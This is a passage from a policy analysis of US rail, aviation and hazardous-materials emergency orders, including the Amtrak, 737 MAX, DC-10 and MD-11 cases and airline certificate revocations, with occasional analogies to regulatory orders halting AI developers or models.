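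The FRA wrote the order to end on the day a permanent rule took effect. PHMSA had asked for comments on tank car safety in September 2013 and published a proposal in August 2014, and the final version had been with the White House budget office since February 2015. The rule took effect in July 2015, so the order lasted less than three months. The rule is still part of the regulations, and a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026), would extend its requirements to a wider class of "high-hazard trains".

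On May 12, 2015, before Order 30 expired, an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at about 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. Nine days later the FRA issued Order 31, its *Emergency Order Under 49 U.S.C. 20104 Establishing Requirements for the National Railroad* (2015). As it had with Metro-North, the FRA found that the accident and the lack of protection against excessive speed created an emergency.

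Amtrak had to make its automatic system enforce the limit for northbound trains at that curve, which it did before resuming service. It had five days to list other curves on its Northeast Corridor where the limit fell by more than 20 mph, and 20 days to submit a plan for them. It also had 30 days to start putting up more speed limit signs. If it could not change the signals at a curve, it could propose an alternative, such as a second employee who would talk to the engineer by radio and could apply the emergency brake.

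Order 31 named only Amtrak but also affected other railroads that ran passenger trains through the same curves. Amtrak's changes had to control those trains too, and any alternative procedures applied to them. Amtrak was the natural company to name because it controlled the signals. Like Order 29, Order 31 had no fixed end date. The FRA said it would reconsider the requirements after reviewing what Amtrak had done, or when positive train control was working on the corridor.

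The Philadelphia accident is a strong argument against limiting an order to the company that has just had a crash. The FRA noted the similarity to Spuyten Duyvil. In 2013 it had ordered only Metro-North to protect places where the speed limit fell by more than 20 mph, while the department sent recommendations to the rest of the industry. At the Philadelphia curve, the limit for northbound trains fell by 30 mph, from 80 to 50. If Order 29 had covered all passenger railroads, Amtrak would have had to change its signals there or put a second person in the cab. Either measure might well have prevented the derailment.

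A wider order in 2013 need not have been expensive either, because railroads whose systems already enforced the lower speed limits would have had little to do beyond checking their lines. The FRA would have had less evidence against the others than it had against Metro-North, but a railroad can check for a missing speed control without waiting for an accident. Hidden dangers are harder to deal with this way. If a regulator cannot tell which AI developers have adequate safeguards, it cannot easily write an order that costs the safe ones almost nothing.

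### Counting tank cars

In Orders 28 and 30, quantities determined which trains the main restrictions covered. The same was true of a third order, which the Secretary of Transportation issued on May 7, 2014, under section 5121(d) of title 49. That section covers hazardous materials in transport. When there is an imminent hazard, it allows restrictions, prohibitions, recalls and out-of-service orders without a prior hearing, but only to the extent necessary to abate the hazard.

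Order 28 covered trains with five or more tank cars of materials that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine. It also covered trains with 20 or more carloads of a wider group that included flammable gases and liquids, certain explosives and the same poisons. The FRA gave no reason for either number. The figure of 20 may have come from industry guidelines, which already set a 50 mph limit for any "key train" with 20 or more loads of hazardous material.

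The threshold for poisons is hard to reconcile with the accidents the FRA described in the same document. In Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, chlorine from a single punctured tank car killed nine people. Yet under Order 28 a railroad could leave a train with four cars of chlorine unattended without writing a plan, even if the train also had 15 cars of ethanol, for a total of 19. The general securement regulations still applied to these trains, as did the parts of the order that covered every cargo.

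Order 30 applied to trains with 20 or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid in a continuous block, or 35 or more anywhere in the train, if at least one was a DOT-111 car or its newer version. The FRA said these thresholds would have covered all the recent accidents it had described involving trains made up of crude oil or ethanol cars, while sparing less dangerous shipments. These reasons explain why the threshold for a block was no higher than 20, but not why it was 20 rather than, say, 15. A train with 34 tank cars was exempt if other cars separated them into blocks of 19 and 15, while a train with a single block of 20 had to slow down. The agency presumably thought that cars close together were more likely to derail and burn together.

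The Secretary's order of May 2014 explained its threshold best. It covered trains carrying at least 1,000,000 gallons of crude oil from the Bakken formation, which lies mainly under North Dakota. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Order Providing for Local Notification of High-Volume Rail Transport* (2014) put this at about 35 tank cars. Each railroad had 30 days to notify the emergency response commission in every state where it ran such trains. The notice had to include the number of trains expected each week in each county, their routes and whom to contact. A railroad that did not notify a state's commission could not run these trains in that state.

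The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Order* gives two main reasons for its threshold. First, all four accidents it describes involved trains with more than 70 tank cars of crude oil. The smallest train, at Lac-Mégantic, had 72, about twice the threshold. Second, the department relied on a water pollution law that requires facilities on land to prepare comprehensive plans for oil spills. That law was a legal precedent for the number, but a train, unlike those facilities, can spill oil anywhere along its route.

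A 34-car train carried roughly 970,000 gallons, at about 28,600 gallons per car, and the railroad did not have to report it. Railroads also did not have to report any amount of ethanol or of crude oil from outside the Bakken region. Trains exempt from reporting could still be dangerous. In Lynchburg, Virginia, a week before the order, just one tank car broke open, but it spilled up to 30,000 gallons into the James River, and responders evacuated about 350 people. Some states learned only that no reportable trains were coming. Union Pacific (2014), for example, told Utah's commission that it ran no Bakken trains above the threshold there.

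The requirements had different thresholds. Suppose that in June 2015 a railroad ran a train with 25 older tank cars of Bakken crude oil in one block, about 710,000 gallons. The railroad needed a plan before it could leave the train unattended on a main line, and it could not run the train faster than 40 mph in the listed urban areas. But it did not have to tell the state about the train, because the cargo was below 1,000,000 gallons.

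As with a compute threshold, a company could tell in advance what each of these thresholds covered. But putting a railroad threshold in the wrong place did limited harm, because crossing it usually meant extra brake checks, a slower trip or a letter to the state. If crossing a threshold required a company to stop work, setting it too low would do much more harm, and companies would have more reason to stay just below it.

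### Which orders stop trains

The FRA issued Emergency Orders No. 20 through No. 34 between the 1990s and October 2025. In most of these 15 orders, those that bind the whole industry set conditions, while those that stop trains apply to a single railroad.

| No. | Whom it bound | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Passenger railroads and affected freight railroads | Required stricter operating rules and safety plans |
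| 21 | Northwestern Pacific | Stopped trains on a named stretch of track |
| 22 | Oregon Pacific | Stopped trains on one bridge |
| 23 | Users of tank cars with certain bolsters | Banned further use of those cars |
| 24 | Railroads with hand-operated main track switches | Required special handling, instruction and testing |
| 25 | Toledo, Peoria and Western | Stopped trains on one bridge |
| 26 | All railroads | Restricted operating employees' use of phones and other devices |
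| 27 | Gulf, Colorado & San Saba | Stopped trains at one road crossing |
| 28 | All railroads | Set conditions for leaving trains unattended |
| 29 | Metro-North | Required a second person in the cab and signal changes |
| 30 | Railroads with large trains of flammable liquid | Limited speed in certain urban areas |
| 31 | Amtrak | Required speed controls at curves |
| 32 | All railroads | Required masks during the COVID-19 pandemic |
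| 33 | Blackwell Northern Gateway | Stopped all trains |
| 34 | Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority | Required inspections and repairs |

Six of these orders bound the industry or a large class of railroads. None stopped those railroads from running trains, though some set wide-ranging conditions. Order 20, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Commuter and Intercity Passenger Railroads, Including Public Authorities Providing Passenger Service*, required new rules and plans to protect passengers in the leading car of a train. The FRA's *Emergency Order Requiring Special Handling, Instruction and Testing of Railroad Operating Rules*, No. 24, dealt with hand-operated switches. The FRA's *Emergency Order Requiring Face Mask Use in Railroad Operations* (2021), No. 32, required railroads to follow a mask requirement from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The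 order would end when the CDC changed or withdrew that requirement, the public health emergency ended, or the FRA rescinded it, whichever came first.

Five orders stopped trains, and each named one railroad. The FRA's *Gulf, Colorado & San Saba Railway; Emergency Order to Prevent Operation* (2012) applied to a single crossing on U.S. Highway 87 in Brady, Texas. The FRA's *Northwestern Pacific Railroad; Emergency Order to Prevent Operation of Trains* (1998) covered much more track, from Arcata, California, to a point near Napa Junction.

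Order 23 is the clearest exception. This fleet-wide order prohibited any company from using tank cars with certain bolsters, the heavy crossbeams in a car's wheel assemblies, but railroads could keep running trains without those cars. The department's February and May 2014 orders on crude oil also contained prohibitions, though neither imposed an unconditional stop on everyone. The February order required all shippers to test Bakken oil before sending it by rail and barred them from using the least protective packing group. The May order went further by requiring a railroad that missed the deadline to stop its large Bakken trains in the state concerned, but the railroad could avoid this by sending the required information.

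The pattern partly reflects the kind of hazard. A bad bridge or crossing is in one place, usually under one company's control, and the simplest way to prevent an accident there is to keep trains off it. Under *Issuance and review of emergency order* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the head of the FRA's track staff can recommend an emergency order that takes a particular piece of track out of service. A dangerous practice, such as parking a train with too few hand brakes set, can exist anywhere, and railroads can change it while they keep running.

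The disruption from stopping service also seems to matter. The FRA made five small carriers or regional lines stop trains, but it imposed only conditions on Metro-North, Amtrak and the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which carry far more people. With only eight orders to single railroads, this could be a coincidence. But it suggests that the FRA is reluctant to stop a service many people depend on, even when only one company provides it. An order halting a leading AI developer might therefore face some of the same practical resistance as an industry-wide halt.

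### SEPTA's fires and the orders since

The case of SEPTA, which runs commuter trains around Philadelphia, shows how disruptive conditions can be. In 2025 five of its Silverliner IV trains caught fire or overheated. In February about 325 passengers had to climb down onto the track bed from a burning train. In August SEPTA gave the FRA a plan to fix the problem, but two more incidents followed in September. One involved a car that had already overheated in June, apparently because SEPTA had installed the wrong replacement part. The other came after several crews had failed to report a warning light and mechanical staff had inspected the car overnight without fixing the fault.

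The FRA responded with *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation* (2025), published in the Federal Register. The agency concluded that it could not rely only on SEPTA's "prior assurances and cooperation". It imposed 14 conditions in addition to immediate duties such as new reporting procedures. Within 30 days SEPTA had to inspect all of its roughly 225 Silverliner IV cars, which dated from the 1970s, and install circuits that shut down equipment when it overheated. It also had to audit repairs daily and investigate the causes of each incident.

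The order expressly let SEPTA keep running the cars, except those being inspected. SEPTA could get full relief by meeting the conditions or by taking the whole fleet out of service, so the FRA left the decision to stop with the company. To inspect 225 cars in 30 days, SEPTA had to finish an average of 7.5 a day.

SEPTA did not finish everything on time. The FRA (2025) extended the deadline for the inspections to November 14 and for the heat protection to December 5, and added three conditions in return. SEPTA later announced that it had inspected all 223 cars in the fleet. Regular schedules were not back on all lines until January 12, 2026, more than three months after the order, according to SEPTA's *Responding to the Federal Railroad Administration Emergency Order*. The difference between a condition and a partial stop was probably not obvious to passengers who had dealt with cancellations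 and skipped stations.

In 2026 the FRA addressed a problem that concerned every railroad with a safety advisory, a milder measure than an emergency order. It acted after seven accidents in which trains had not followed the restricted speed rule, which requires an engineer to go slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle. *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) reminded railroads of the rules and recommended ways to improve compliance. The FRA had cited fewer accidents for most of its emergency orders, so the number of accidents alone does not determine which measure it uses.

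### Changing or contesting an order

A railroad that objects to an emergency order can seek relief without first bringing a formal challenge. Under Orders 28 to 31, it could ask the FRA's safety chief to approve a different precaution that was at least as safe, and the agency could agree without amending the order. This is especially useful in an industry-wide order, because one requirement may not suit every railroad. The FRA has also changed an order for all railroads after informal comments from railroads and unions, amending Order 24 to clarify the requirements and offer more relief.

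Relief from an order against one railroad can be gradual too. The FRA's *Eureka Southern Railroad Company (a.k.a. Northwestern Pacific Railroad); Notice of Limited Relief* allowed a railroad under an older order, No. 14, to carry hazardous materials for certain necessary purposes if it followed specified procedures.

A company that denies there is an emergency has to seek formal review, and the two statutes have different deadlines. The 2014 Bakken order gave railroads 20 days to file a petition with evidence that there was no imminent hazard. The Secretary then had 30 days to grant or deny relief, or to find that the hazard still existed and extend the order. Section 20104 sets no filing deadline, but its 30-day limit on review runs from the order, so a railroad that spends three weeks gathering evidence leaves the agency only about nine days to finish.

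A temporary order may also expire, or give way to a permanent rule, before a lawsuit is worth bringing. The industry has challenged permanent requirements in court, including the FRA's rule on two-person train crews, which it called government overreach. A divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld that rule in 2026, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. The majority accepted that the agency had reasonably justified the rule on safety grounds.

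## Grounding every aircraft of one design

The FRA's ban on tank cars with certain bolsters applied to a type of equipment rather than to a company or an operating practice. Such orders are rare on the railroads but common in aviation. When the FAA finds a dangerous flaw in one aircraft, it usually acts on every aircraft of the same design, whichever airline owns it.

### Why the order follows the design

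Before an airliner enters service, the FAA approves its design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Aircraft of the same type are therefore alike in most ways that matter for safety, and a design flaw found in one is probably in the others.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product, such as an aircraft or engine, has an unsafe condition and that others of the same design probably have it or will develop it. The agency does not have to inspect the other aircraft or show that their owners did anything wrong. One crash may be enough for the first finding, and the shared design is much of the evidence for the second.

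An owner who thinks a particular aircraft is safe has to persuade the FAA. A directive applies even if the owner has already modified or repaired the part in question. Anyone can propose a different way to address the hazard, but can use it only after an FAA manager approves it. Each flight that doesn't comply with the directive is a separate violation.

How well the presumption works depends on where the flaw came from. An error in flight control software is in every aircraft that runs it. A mistake at the factory may affect only some of the aircraft built there, and a bad maintenance practice may affect only one or two airlines. Just after a crash, the FAA often has to decide which aircraft to ground before it knows which kind of flaw it is dealing with.

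Copies of an AI model are even more alike than aircraft of one design, since their parameters are identical. If thousands of businesses ran the same model, a flaw in one copy would be in all of them. It is less clear whether an order should also cover models derived from that model, and the AI bills of 2026 would have to settle this.

### An order or a rule

The FAA can ground a design in two ways. The first is an immediately effective order under section 46105(c) of title 49. According to the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the Administrator need only be "of the opinion" that an emergency exists, and can then act with or without notice and without following the procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act. The section also covers emergency regulations. Section 40113(a) adds a general power to issue orders for aviation safety, and the FAA cited both sections when it grounded the 737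 MAX.

Like the railroad power, the FAA's emergency power has far fewer conditions than the one Congress gave PHMSA in 2016, and the FAA's orders do not lapse after a set period. Until 1994 the aviation statute referred to "just and reasonable" measures that were essential for safety. Congress dropped those words as surplus when it restated the transport laws that year, so it presumably did not mean to widen the power. The main remaining condition is that the FAA must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency and give that proceeding priority when practicable.

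The second way is an emergency airworthiness directive, which amends the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA sends it to all known US owners and operators, and it binds each of them on receipt. The agency then publishes it in the Federal Register to bind everyone else. The FAA must find good cause to skip asking for comments first, but that finding also frees it from analyzing the effect on small businesses. When the FAA grounded the MD-11, it said it had no definitive data on what the inspections and repairs would cost.

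The two forms are equally fast, but they can end differently. Because the MD-11 directive set a condition for flying again, the FAA could let aircraft return by approving a method of inspection and repair, without issuing another rule. The 737 MAX order had no such condition for ordinary flights, so it remained in force until the FAA issued a second order to change or rescind it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

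On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737-8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA first responded with a directive that let the aircraft keep flying. According to the FAA, it required airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for cases in which the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface on the tail, keeps turning without the pilots' command. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

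China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. On March 12 the FAA still said publicly that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft the next day because new evidence suggested that the two accidents might have the same cause. Investigators had learned from the wreckage how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after takeoff, and analysts had refined the satellite data on its flight path.

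In its order, the FAA did not name a faulty part or conclude that the design was unsafe. It also grounded the 737-9, which had not crashed, because it shared "nearly identical design features" with the model that had. To issue a directive, the FAA would formally have needed stronger evidence, enough to find an unsafe condition that was likely to exist in other aircraft. That may be why it used an order. But the difference is probably small in practice, because the FAA later made those findings for the MD-11 while investigators were still looking for the cause of its crash.

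The order barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere in the world, and barred everyone, including foreign airlines, from flying it in US territory. A foreign airline could still fly it between two other countries if their governments allowed it. Southwest, American and United had 72 of the 387 in service worldwide. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and a pilot who disobeyed faced a penalty of up to $1,466 per flight.

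Boeing could keep building the aircraft, and did so until January 2020. The FAA also allowed for experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes in flight. An order halting AI development might need a similar exception for research into the hazard, but that exception would be harder to write because studying a dangerous model can require running it or training it further.

Investigators traced both crashes to software that repeatedly pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. The FAA proposed a permanent directive on August 6, 2020, took comments and approved Boeing's revised design on November 17. The next day it issued Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, which required airlines to install new flight control and display software, revise the flight manual and change the wiring to the stabilizer, among other work.

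The FAA then withdrew its emergency order in stages:

- For new aircraft built to the revised design, the order ended immediately, on November 18.
- It also ended that day for foreign aircraft in US airspace, though the FAA said it could restrict any whose home regulator did not require the new design or something at least as safe.
- For existing US aircraft, the order ended only when the FAA published the directive on November 20. The directive itself then prohibited each aircraft from flying until its owner had made the changes.

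This left no gap between the emergency order and the permanent rule, and airlines and the public could comment on the repairs while the aircraft stayed grounded. But the FAA published its proposal 512 days after the order, although the statute required it to begin a proceeding immediately. The directive's file number dates from 2019, so the agency had probably started work well before it published the proposal. The duty to begin has little force without a deadline for finishing, but a deadline could have pushed the FAA to approve an inadequate repair.

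### Five groundings

The length of a grounding depends much more on how difficult the problem is to fix than on how many aircraft have it.

| Aircraft | Grounded | US aircraft covered | FAA allowed return | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | June 6, 1979 | 138 | July 13, 1979 | Mainly maintenance |
| 787 | January 16, 2013 | 6 | April 2013 | Battery design |
| 737 MAX | March 13, 2019 | 72 | November 2020 | Flight control software |
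| 737-9 with door plugs | January 6, 2024 | 144 | January 24, 2024 | Missing bolts |
| MD-11, then related types | November 8, 2025 | 109, then 167 | May 2026 | Cracked bearing in an engine mount |

The 787 grounding followed two battery failures in nine days. On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. On January 16, a battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA issued an emergency directive the same day. United was the only US airline with 787s and had six of the 50 in service worldwide, so this fleet-wide order bound only one American company. Other countries also grounded their 787s.

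The FAA let the 787 return to service before investigators had finished. In April it approved changes that included more insulation between the battery cells and a steel box that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, later attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, but could not establish conclusively what had caused the short. As with the lower pressure on the Keystone pipeline, the FAA did not need to know the cause if the new precautions worked regardless of it. A regulator could lift a halt on AI development on the same basis, but only if it had good evidence that a developer could contain a model that behaved dangerously.

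In January 2024 the FAA grounded only some aircraft of one model. On January 5 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening used as an emergency exit on aircraft with more seats. The FAA's directive the next day covered about 171 aircraft worldwide, 144 of them at Alaska and United, and left out 737-9s that had a working exit instead of a plug. This was a good way to narrow the order because an airline could tell at once which of its aircraft had plugs.

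The FAA did not extend that order to the older 737-900ER, which has the same kind of door plug. On January 21 it only recommended that airlines inspect the plugs on that model, which had flown for more than 11 million hours without a similar problem. The NTSB soon reported that the Alaska aircraft had apparently left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that held the plug in place. The fault therefore lay in how Boeing had built the aircraft, not in the approved design. When the FAA approved the inspections for the grounded aircraft on January 24, it also said it would not let Boeing expand 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control.

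### The DC-10 in 1979

The FAA repeatedly changed its mind about which DC-10s to ground. On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Chicago. The damage made the left wing lose lift, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 271 people on board. According to Judge Robb (1981) in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*, the FAA ordered inspections of the pylon mounts on May 28. These revealed cracks and other defects, and the next day the FAA grounded all US DC-10s until they had been inspected more thoroughly.

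By June 2 the NTSB had linked a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, recommended removing the engine before the pylon. Some mechanics instead removed both together with a forklift, and misaligning them by even a fraction of an inch during reinstallation could crack the mount. FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond then grounded only the aircraft whose engines and pylons had been removed together, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

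Critics thought this was too timid. The Airline Passengers Association, a company that sold flight insurance, brought two lawsuits to make the FAA ground every DC-10. One judge deferred to the agency, but another, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the planes grounded. An agency can therefore be sued for making an emergency order too narrow as well as too broad.

On the evening of June 5, the FAA confirmed that two American Airlines DC-10s had cracks that the first inspections had missed. At 2:20 the next morning, Bond suspended the design's type certificate and the airworthiness certificate of every US-registered DC-10. Later that day he issued a regulation banning foreign DC-10s from US airspace.

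The FAA first thought that maintenance had not caused the newly discovered cracks, but later concluded from the airline's records that maintenance was the cause. The wider grounding therefore rested partly on a mistake. It was still reasonable, because inspectors had missed cracks they were looking for. They had also found a failed structural part in the pylon of a United DC-10, and the forklift procedure apparently did not explain the failure. Keeping to the narrower order would have meant relying on inspections and a theory of the cause that were both in doubt.

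### Foreign aircraft and *British Caledonian v. Bond*

European governments suspended the certificates of their own DC-10s after the FAA acted, but they let the aircraft fly again before the FAA did. European regulators and airlines agreed on an inspection and maintenance program in mid-June, and representatives of 14 nations endorsed it in Zurich on June 18. Britain put its aircraft back into service the next day, and other countries followed. The FAA kept these aircraft out of US airspace until it lifted all the restrictions on July 13.

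British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair challenged the ban in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. They relied mainly on international agreements, especially the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Article 33 requires each country to recognize airworthiness certificates from the country where an aircraft is registered, as long as that country's requirements meet the treaty's minimum standards. The Federal Aviation Act required the FAA to act consistently with US treaties.

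The government argued that the case was moot because the ban had ended. The court disagreed, since the ban had been too short for anyone to litigate fully and the government could easily impose another. Robb noted that aviation authorities are often unsure at first why an aircraft crashed. The court also rejected the argument that the treaty raised political questions that judges should leave to the executive branch. It held that Article 33 was self-executing, so courts could apply it without further legislation.

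On the merits, the court decided that the FAA could reject a foreign certificate only if the other country had failed to meet the minimum standards. The FAA had never said that any had. The government offered several other justifications, and the court accepted none of them:

- Article 9(b) of the treaty lets a country temporarily prohibit flying over its territory in an emergency. The court read this as a power to close airspace to all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not to exclude one type over doubts about its design.
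- Agreements with individual countries allowed immediate action if a country was not maintaining safety standards. The court acknowledged that it was diplomatically awkward to accuse another government of this, but wrote that if the United States wanted to rely on such a failure, it "must grasp that nettle".
- The government also argued that the foreign certificates depended on the US type certificate, which Bond had suspended. The court did not decide whether that argument could ever succeed, because nothing in the record showed that the foreign certificates rested on the American one. Britain had taken the US certification into account but had required additional evidence.
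- The sections of the Federal Aviation Act that Bond had cited did not override the duty to comply with treaties.

The court set aside the ban in 1981, about two years after it had ended. The airlines won because the United States had promised to respect other governments' judgments about safety, and an emergency did not by itself cancel that promise. The decision limited the FAA's power over foreign aircraft, but it did not question the grounding of American ones or say that the evidence of danger was too weak.

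The 737 MAX order of 2019 raised the same problem. It barred foreign 737 MAXs from US territory, and the FAA again made no finding that other countries' standards were too low. A foreign airline might have had a good case, but it had little reason to sue because so many governments had already grounded the aircraft. When the FAA lifted the order in 2020, it cited Article 33 as its basis for restricting foreign aircraft in the future. It would now test whether the other country required something at least as safe as the revised US design, which may still be stricter than the treaty's minimum standards.

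### The MD-11 since November 2025

The MD-11, a later version of the DC-10, was also grounded after an engine and pylon came off during takeoff. On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed just after leaving Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three people on board and 12 on the ground, according to the aviation site aero.de's *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026).

UPS and FedEx each grounded their MD-11s before the FAA issued its directive on November 8, as OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025) reported. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had also recommended a grounding, according to Broderick in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*. After the directive, the companies could no longer decide for themselves when to resume flights. Owners can normally get permission to fly a grounded aircraft to a repair base, but the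 FAA ruled this out for the MD-11 unless it specifically approved an alternative.

The first directive covered 109 US-registered aircraft. On November 14, the FAA added the MD-10 and DC-10, which raised the total by 58. It cited the similar design of their pylons but did not report cracks in any of them. Few of the added aircraft were flying. ch-aviation, which tracks airline fleets, counted only seven active DC-10s in the United States, four of which belonged to the firefighting company 10 Tanker Air Carrier. It listed another 11 aircraft of the added types as stored. Widening the order disrupted little, so the FAA needed only modest evidence to justify it.

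A regulator that had halted one AI developer could extend the order to others that used the same dangerous training method, but it would first need to know which methods the other developers used. The FAA can compare two pylon designs because manufacturers must submit them for approval. A compute threshold would be a poor substitute, because two models that each took 10^26 operations to train may have little else in common.

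AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reports that investigators found fatigue cracks in a bearing in the rear mount of the UPS aircraft's left pylon. TTNews' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports that Boeing had warned operators in 2011 that the part had failed on three other aircraft. The NTSB was examining how UPS had applied the inspection instructions that came with that warning. If UPS had applied them badly, an order against UPS alone might have looked sufficient in hindsight. But the earlier failures suggest that the bearing was weak, and the FAA could hardly have determined whether UPS or the bearing was at fault within four days of the crash.

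The grounding lasted six months because there was no approved way to inspect and repair the aircraft when it began. In April 2026, Representative McGarvey of Kentucky (2026) urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. Instead, the FAA approved Boeing's inspection and repair procedures in May, and FedEx flew at least two of its MD-11s on the weekend of May 9. UPS had already retired its MD-11s, so even an order that let the aircraft return was enough to end their use at one of the two largest operators.

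By September 30, FedEx had returned most of its 29 MD-11s to service, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). In late November one of them ran off the end of a runway in Miami, and the NTSB is investigating. On December 1 FedEx announced an order for 16 new Boeing cargo jets. It plans to retire its last MD-11s by 2032.

### The Galaxy Note 7

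In October 2016 the Department of Transportation applied the same approach to a phone, Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, because some of its batteries were overheating and catching fire. The department banned the phone from all flights to, from and within the United States, starting at noon on October 15. Passengers could not carry it on board or pack it in their luggage, and nobody could ship it as air cargo. Airlines had to refuse boarding to anyone they knew had one. If the crew noticed a Note 7 during a flight, they had to make sure its owner switched it off and kept it out of the overhead bin.

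The department used the hazardous materials power in section 5121(d), which it had also used for the 2014 order on Bakken crude oil. No airline had done anything wrong, and most passengers with the phone had just bought a popular product. The order bound them because they could bring the hazard into a cabin, while Samsung could not remove it from phones it had already sold.

The chance that any one phone would overheat was small. Samsung had received 96 reports of overheating in the United States, where it had sold about 1.9 million Note 7s, or roughly one report for every 20,000 phones. But a battery fire in the air can be extremely dangerous, and the ban's burden on passengers was fairly small, since Samsung was offering refunds and exchanges. The department could therefore act on a much lower probability of harm than it would have needed to ground an airline's fleet.

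The authorities had started with a narrower class of phones. In September Samsung recalled the original phones and gave customers replacements with batteries from another supplier, while the FAA advised passengers not to use or charge the recalled phones on board. On October 5 a replacement phone began smoking on a Southwest Airlines plane in Louisville before takeoff, and the crew evacuated it. The recall grew to include every Note 7 on October 13, and the department announced its ban the next day. Samsung later found that the two suppliers' batteries had different defects. The first recall had failed because it was based on the assumption that only one supplier's batteries were faulty.

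The ban was harder to enforce than a grounding. The FAA can easily tell whether one of 72 airliners has taken off, but airlines had to rely mainly on passengers to admit they were carrying the phone. An order against an AI model that anyone could download would be harder still to enforce, because its users would not have to pass through a checkpoint like an airport gate. In January 2017, after customers had returned most of the phones, the department stopped requiring airlines to warn passengers about the Note 7 before boarding, but it kept the ban in place.

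## Orders against one airline and against all airlines

The FAA can ground an airline as well as an aircraft design. Every airline needs an FAA certificate to operate, and if the agency suspends or revokes it, that airline has to stop flying while competitors with the same aircraft continue. The FAA can also restrict all airlines at once, as it did in November 2025 when air traffic control was short of staff.

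### Suspending or revoking a certificate

Under section 44709 of title 49, the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides after an investigation that safety and the public interest require it. Normally the FAA must first tell the company the charges and hear its answer, and an appeal to the NTSB puts the order on hold until the board decides. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the hearing and make the order effective immediately, even if the company appeals.

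The airline has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review the claim that there is an emergency. The board has five days to respond, and if it finds no emergency, the airline can fly during its appeal. The appeal is due within 10 days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, and the board has 60 days to decide it.

NTSB review is more independent than the review railroads and pipeline operators get. The NTSB is separate from the Department of Transportation and does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact, while the department itself conducts the first review of its railroad and pipeline orders.

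In February 2026 the FAA (2026) revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a charter operator in Houston. It alleged that managers had recorded tests that at least 10 pilots never took, and that the company had used unqualified pilots on at least 170 flights as a result. The alleged false entries ended in November 2024, 15 months before the order, so the case for an emergency seems to have depended on the FAA's other finding, that StarFlite still lacked managers who could keep its flights safe. This evidence would not have justified grounding any other charter company.

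### Air Trek

An emergency order can ground a company for a long time even if the FAA cannot prove most of its case. In May 2008 the agency suspended the certificate of Air Trek, an air ambulance operator in Punta Gorda, Florida. In June it replaced the suspension with a revocation, based on 38 factual allegations and 14 violations. AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"* (2009) reports that by the fourth day of a nine-day hearing, the FAA had withdrawn most of the allegations and nine of the violations.

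The judge, William Pope, found two violations related to flight operations, both at a base in Virginia that Air Trek had closed more than a year before the revocation. Pilots there had not followed the company's procedures for reporting mechanical problems and calculating weight and balance. But management had not "directed, caused or permitted" this, according to AIN's *NTSB judge reinstates Air Trek's certificate* (2008), so the FAA had not shown that the company was unfit to hold a certificate.

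Pope reduced the revocation to a suspension that would last until Air Trek satisfied the FAA that it could operate safely. The FAA appealed and lost in April 2009, when the NTSB called its brief "long on argument and short on proof". By then Air Trek had been grounded for 11 months, and it still could not fly because the FAA had not set a schedule for it to demonstrate compliance. AIN's *FAA loses appeal Air Trek revocation* (2009) reports that, according to one of its owners, Air Trek had spent $300,000 on its defense and on costs such as aircraft maintenance. Its lawyer put the lost revenue in the millions.

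The statutory deadlines did little to help Air Trek. Five days is hardly enough to test 38 allegations, and the full appeal took about ten months instead of 60 days. Air Trek may have waived the 60-day limit, as companies can, to get more time to prepare. A small company has to choose between preparing its defense in a hurry and staying shut down for longer.

### ValuJet's agreed shutdown

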